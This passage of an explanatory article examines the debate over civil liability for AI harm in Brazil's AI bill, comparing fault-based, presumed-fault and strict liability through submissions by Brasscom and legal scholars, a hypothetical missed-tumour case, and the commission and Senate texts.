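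The Senate also made the preliminary classification voluntary for most systems, but kept it compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI. Companies still had to carry out impact assessments for high-risk systems and publish the conclusions. A developer of hiring software could therefore skip the preliminary classification, but its product would still count as high-risk.

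## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Gallindo devoted four sentences of his speech to civil liability. He told the jurists that the LGPD had done very well in creating a new liability regime for personal data, and recommended that they consider the same regime for AI. He called it *responsabilidade subjetiva imprópria* and said that legal scholars and the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) accepted it.

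The phrase literally means "improper fault-based liability". Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban used it later on the same panel and also called it fault-based liability with a special burden of proof, which means presumed fault.

### What the LGPD provides

In the Senado Federal's transcript, Gallindo places this liability regime in article 4 of the LGPD, and the commission's final report repeats the number. Gallindo or the stenographer probably meant article 42, since the liability rules are in articles 42 to 45. Article 4 lists the kinds of data processing that the law does not cover, such as journalism and national defence.

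Under article 42, anyone who causes damage by processing personal data in breach of data protection law must repair it. Article 43 lets a defendant avoid liability only by proving that it did not process the data, that it did not break the law, or that the damage was entirely the fault of the data subject or a third party. The second defence supports Gallindo's reading, because a company that can show it followed the rules does not have to pay.

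But scholars still disagreed about that reading, which Gallindo presented as settled. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, and Danilo Doneda, another member, had leaned towards strict liability in a 2018 article on the new law, because they saw data processing as inherently risky. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, also read the law as imposing strict liability, while Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes of the State University of Rio de Janeiro (Uerj) defended the fault-based reading.

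He did not name an STJ ruling either, and the LGPD had been in force for less than two years. He may have meant that the court accepts presumed fault in general. It does, and applies the rule to cosmetic surgeons, but that is not evidence of what the LGPD contains.

Copying the LGPD's regime also poses a practical difficulty. Under the LGPD, a company can defend itself by showing that it complied with a long list of legal duties. An AI law would need similarly detailed duties for that defence to mean much, but Brasscom wanted to leave most of the detail to industry codes and standards. A company could then have shown that it was not at fault by showing that it had followed rules its own association had helped to write.

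### The written argument

In the liability section of its June submission, Brasscom asks for plain fault-based liability within Brazil's existing civil law. Some of the wording closely follows Bill 21/2020, which made fault the default rule for AI. The section does not mention the LGPD.

One company may supply the data for an AI system, another may develop it, and others may sell, own or use it. Because each controls only part of the chain, Brasscom wanted the law to hold liable the party best placed to identify and manage the part that caused the damage. It added that a system that learns can behave in ways nobody foresaw, so harm can occur even when every company did all it could and the system had no defect. AI is also often one component of a larger product or service, so a court has to establish whether the AI caused the damage at all.

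Brasscom concluded from this that strict liability would make companies pay for unforeseeable events, things outside their control and harm that AI did not cause. It thought this would deter investment.

The point about components does not support that conclusion, because even under strict liability the victim has to prove that the system caused the harm. The point about the chain is better, but it is mainly about how companies should divide the compensation. Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, told the commission in May that strict liability lets the victim claim from any of the companies, which can argue about fault among themselves afterwards.

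Unforeseeable harm is the hardest case. Although it seems unfair to charge a careful company for an accident nobody could have predicted, the victim could not have predicted it either. Unlike the victim, the company chose to put the system into use and can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

Brasscom made one concession. It said the law should allow courts to reverse the burden of proof "em casos específicos" (in specific cases), but did not say which ones. This was narrower than Gallindo's April recommendation of presumed fault as a general rule. Brazilian judges could already reverse the burden for consumers, and in other lawsuits where one side could not reasonably get the evidence, so the concession may have added nothing to existing law.

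Brasscom also wanted the rules to take a company's precautions into account, and suggested linking liability to external certification. Ivar Hartmann of Insper made a more specific proposal, which the Senado Federal summarises in the final report. A company that signed up to a set of concrete good-practice obligations, and could show that it had met them, would be exempt from strict liability. Hartmann thought strict liability on its own was the worst option because AI is inherently unpredictable. His scheme would give companies a clear reason to take precautions, but the victims of a company that followed the rules would still go uncompensated.

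### Medon and Yamaji

Commission member Filipe Medon, who wrote a book on AI and civil liability, discussed liability during questions on Gallindo's panel. By then, several speakers had defended fault-based liability. On the previous panel, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil had cited a European Parliament resolution of 20 October 2020 that, he said, applied it to low-risk AI.

Medon replied that the resolution used presumed fault, not pure fault-based liability, and only for lower-risk systems. He was answering the morning's speakers in general and did not name Gallindo, whose proposal already included the presumption. His correction applies to Gallindo only on the limit to lower-risk systems, because Gallindo had recommended presumed fault for AI without that limit.

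The resolution requested legislation but was not itself law. Its proposed text would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. Other operators could avoid liability by proving due diligence, for example in choosing, monitoring and updating the system, but not by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This limit on their defence would rule out much of what Brasscom later said about systems that learn.

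Yamaji responded to Medon, though Gallindo did not. She also favoured fault-based liability, possibly with the burden of proof reversed, and saw no reason to confine it to low risks. She said Italian courts had looked at whether the defendant took adequate safety measures, even when the risk was somewhat higher. She named no cases, but may have meant article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code, under which anyone who causes damage through a dangerous activity must pay unless they prove they took all suitable measures to avoid it.

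This is a good answer to Medon because it shows that a legal system can apply presumed fault to dangerous activities and still demand a lot from defendants. The riskier the system, the more precautions the company would have to prove it took. But presumed fault does not help someone seriously harmed by a careful company.

### The civil lawyers' case for strict liability

Two weeks later, on 13 May, the commission held its panel on liability, with Mulholland, Guedes, Rosenvald and Anderson Schreiber, also of Uerj. All four criticised the fault rule in Bill 21/2020. Senado Federal's transcript shows that they also wanted the bill to leave out liability altogether. Schreiber compared a single liability rule for AI to a single rule for every technique in medicine.

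They argued that Brazil already had suitable rules. The Civil Code imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature, the Consumer Defence Code imposes it for defective products and services, and the Constitution imposes it on the state. A special fault rule for AI could therefore leave some victims with less protection than if an older technology had injured them.

Mulholland focused on how hard it is for victims to prove fault when a system is opaque. She also doubted that strict liability would hold back innovation, recalling that people had predicted the same of the consumer code in 1990. Production kept growing, though nobody knows how much faster it would have grown under a milder law.

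Rosenvald's comparison with employees is probably the strongest argument of the session. An employer in Brazil is liable for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that person carefully. By the same reasoning, a company that gives the same task to an algorithm and benefits from doing so should be no less liable. Under a fault rule, it could reduce its liability by replacing a person with software. Rosenvald still wanted judges to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and proposed rewarding exceptional diligence within a strict liability regime.

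The panel wanted different liability rules for different parties. Guedes said that if she had to choose one regime for the makers of a driverless car or a medical app, she would choose strict liability. A doctor who follows the app's recommendation still makes the final decision and cannot use the app as an excuse. But the consumer code holds professionals like doctors liable only if they are at fault, and she would keep that rule.

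### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses software to flag possible tumours on lung scans. The software misses one, and doctors find it eight months later. The delay costs the patient R$300,000 in treatment and lost income, and she sues the developer.

In one version of the story, the developer never tested the software on the older type of scanner the hospital uses, and it works badly there. In the other, the developer tested it properly on that scanner and it found 94 out of 100 tumours, but this patient's tumour was one of the few it misses.

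| | Developer skipped the test | Developer tested properly |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain fault** | The patient wins only if she can find out about the missing test and prove it mattered | The patient loses |
| **Presumed fault** | The patient wins, because the developer cannot show that it took proper care | The developer produces its test records and the patient loses |
| **Strict liability** | The patient wins | The patient wins |

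The patient has to prove causation under all three rules. If the tumour was already untreatable on the day of the scan, she may receive little or no compensation. Mulholland thought that causation would be a bigger obstacle in AI cases than identifying the damage.

Presumed fault makes a big difference to the patient when the developer was careless, because she doesn't have to prove it, but only strict liability helps her if the developer was careful.

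However, the second version also shows a problem with strict liability. If careful radiologists working alone miss ten tumours in 100, the software prevents four of those misses, but its developer would have to pay for the other six, while the radiologists would pay for none of their ten. Brasscom could have made this argument in its liability section, since it had already said that regulators should compare AI with the process it replaces.

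How much this matters depends on the cost of insurance. If 10,000 scans include 100 tumours and every miss costs R$300,000, the six misses cost R$1.8 million, or R$180 per scan. A hospital might pay that for a better test, or it might go back to using radiologists alone. All four speakers on the May panel were open to compulsory insurance, although Schreiber warned that someone would have to work out the details, which for compensation funds meant deciding who would contribute and who would manage the money.

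In practice, the patient might not need the AI law. If the hospital is private, she can use the consumer code. Her claim would still depend on whether there was a defect, and software that misses six tumours in 100 may not be defective. If the hospital is public, the state's strict liability applies. A special rule for AI would matter more to someone with no consumer relationship, such as a job applicant whom a company's ranking software wrongly rejected.

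### The two tiers in the draft

The commission went against the civil lawyers' advice and included a chapter on liability. Article 27 of the draft required a supplier or operator that caused damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. Liability was strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and the draft presumed fault for all others.

Gallindo's spoken proposal was therefore kept only for the lower tier. Medical diagnosis and recruitment were both on the high-risk list, so the patient and the job applicant would both have benefited from strict liability. This gave companies another reason to dispute which uses belonged on the list.

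Under Article 28, a company could avoid liability by proving that it had not marketed, used or profited from the system, or that the damage came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external chance event. Brazilian courts generally use "external" for events unconnected with the risks of the business. A model's unpredictable output would probably not qualify, so Brasscom's argument about unforeseeable behaviour would have failed for high-risk systems.

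Brasscom got more of what it wanted on how liability would be divided among companies. The chapter covered only suppliers and operators, and under strict liability each would be liable to the extent of its participation in the damage. That wording could force a victim to pursue each company for its share, a much weaker protection than the joint liability Rosenvald had described. Article 29 would have preserved consumers' existing rights. The chapter did not require insurance.

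The two tiers closely resemble those in the European Parliament's resolution, which never became law. The European Commission proposed a milder directive on AI liability in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. But the EU extended its strict liability for defective products to software in 2024.

### The Senate's version

The Senate dropped the two tiers from the version of Bill 2338/2023 that it passed in December 2024. Consumer cases stay under the consumer code, and other cases under the Civil Code and any special legislation. To decide which regime applies, a court must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the kind of parties involved. The judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

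This is close to what the civil lawyers had recommended, since it relies on existing law. It is also closer to Brasscom's written submission than the commission's draft was, because it keeps the civil law framework and reverses the burden of proof only in certain cases. But Brasscom did not get fault as the general rule. A court can still find that a use of AI is risky by nature and apply strict liability under the Civil Code.

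This flexibility makes liability less predictable. The rejected job applicant would have known before suing that liability was strict under the commission's draft, but under the Senate's version the applicant and the company might have to argue about that in court first. By November 2026, neither house had passed any later liability rules.
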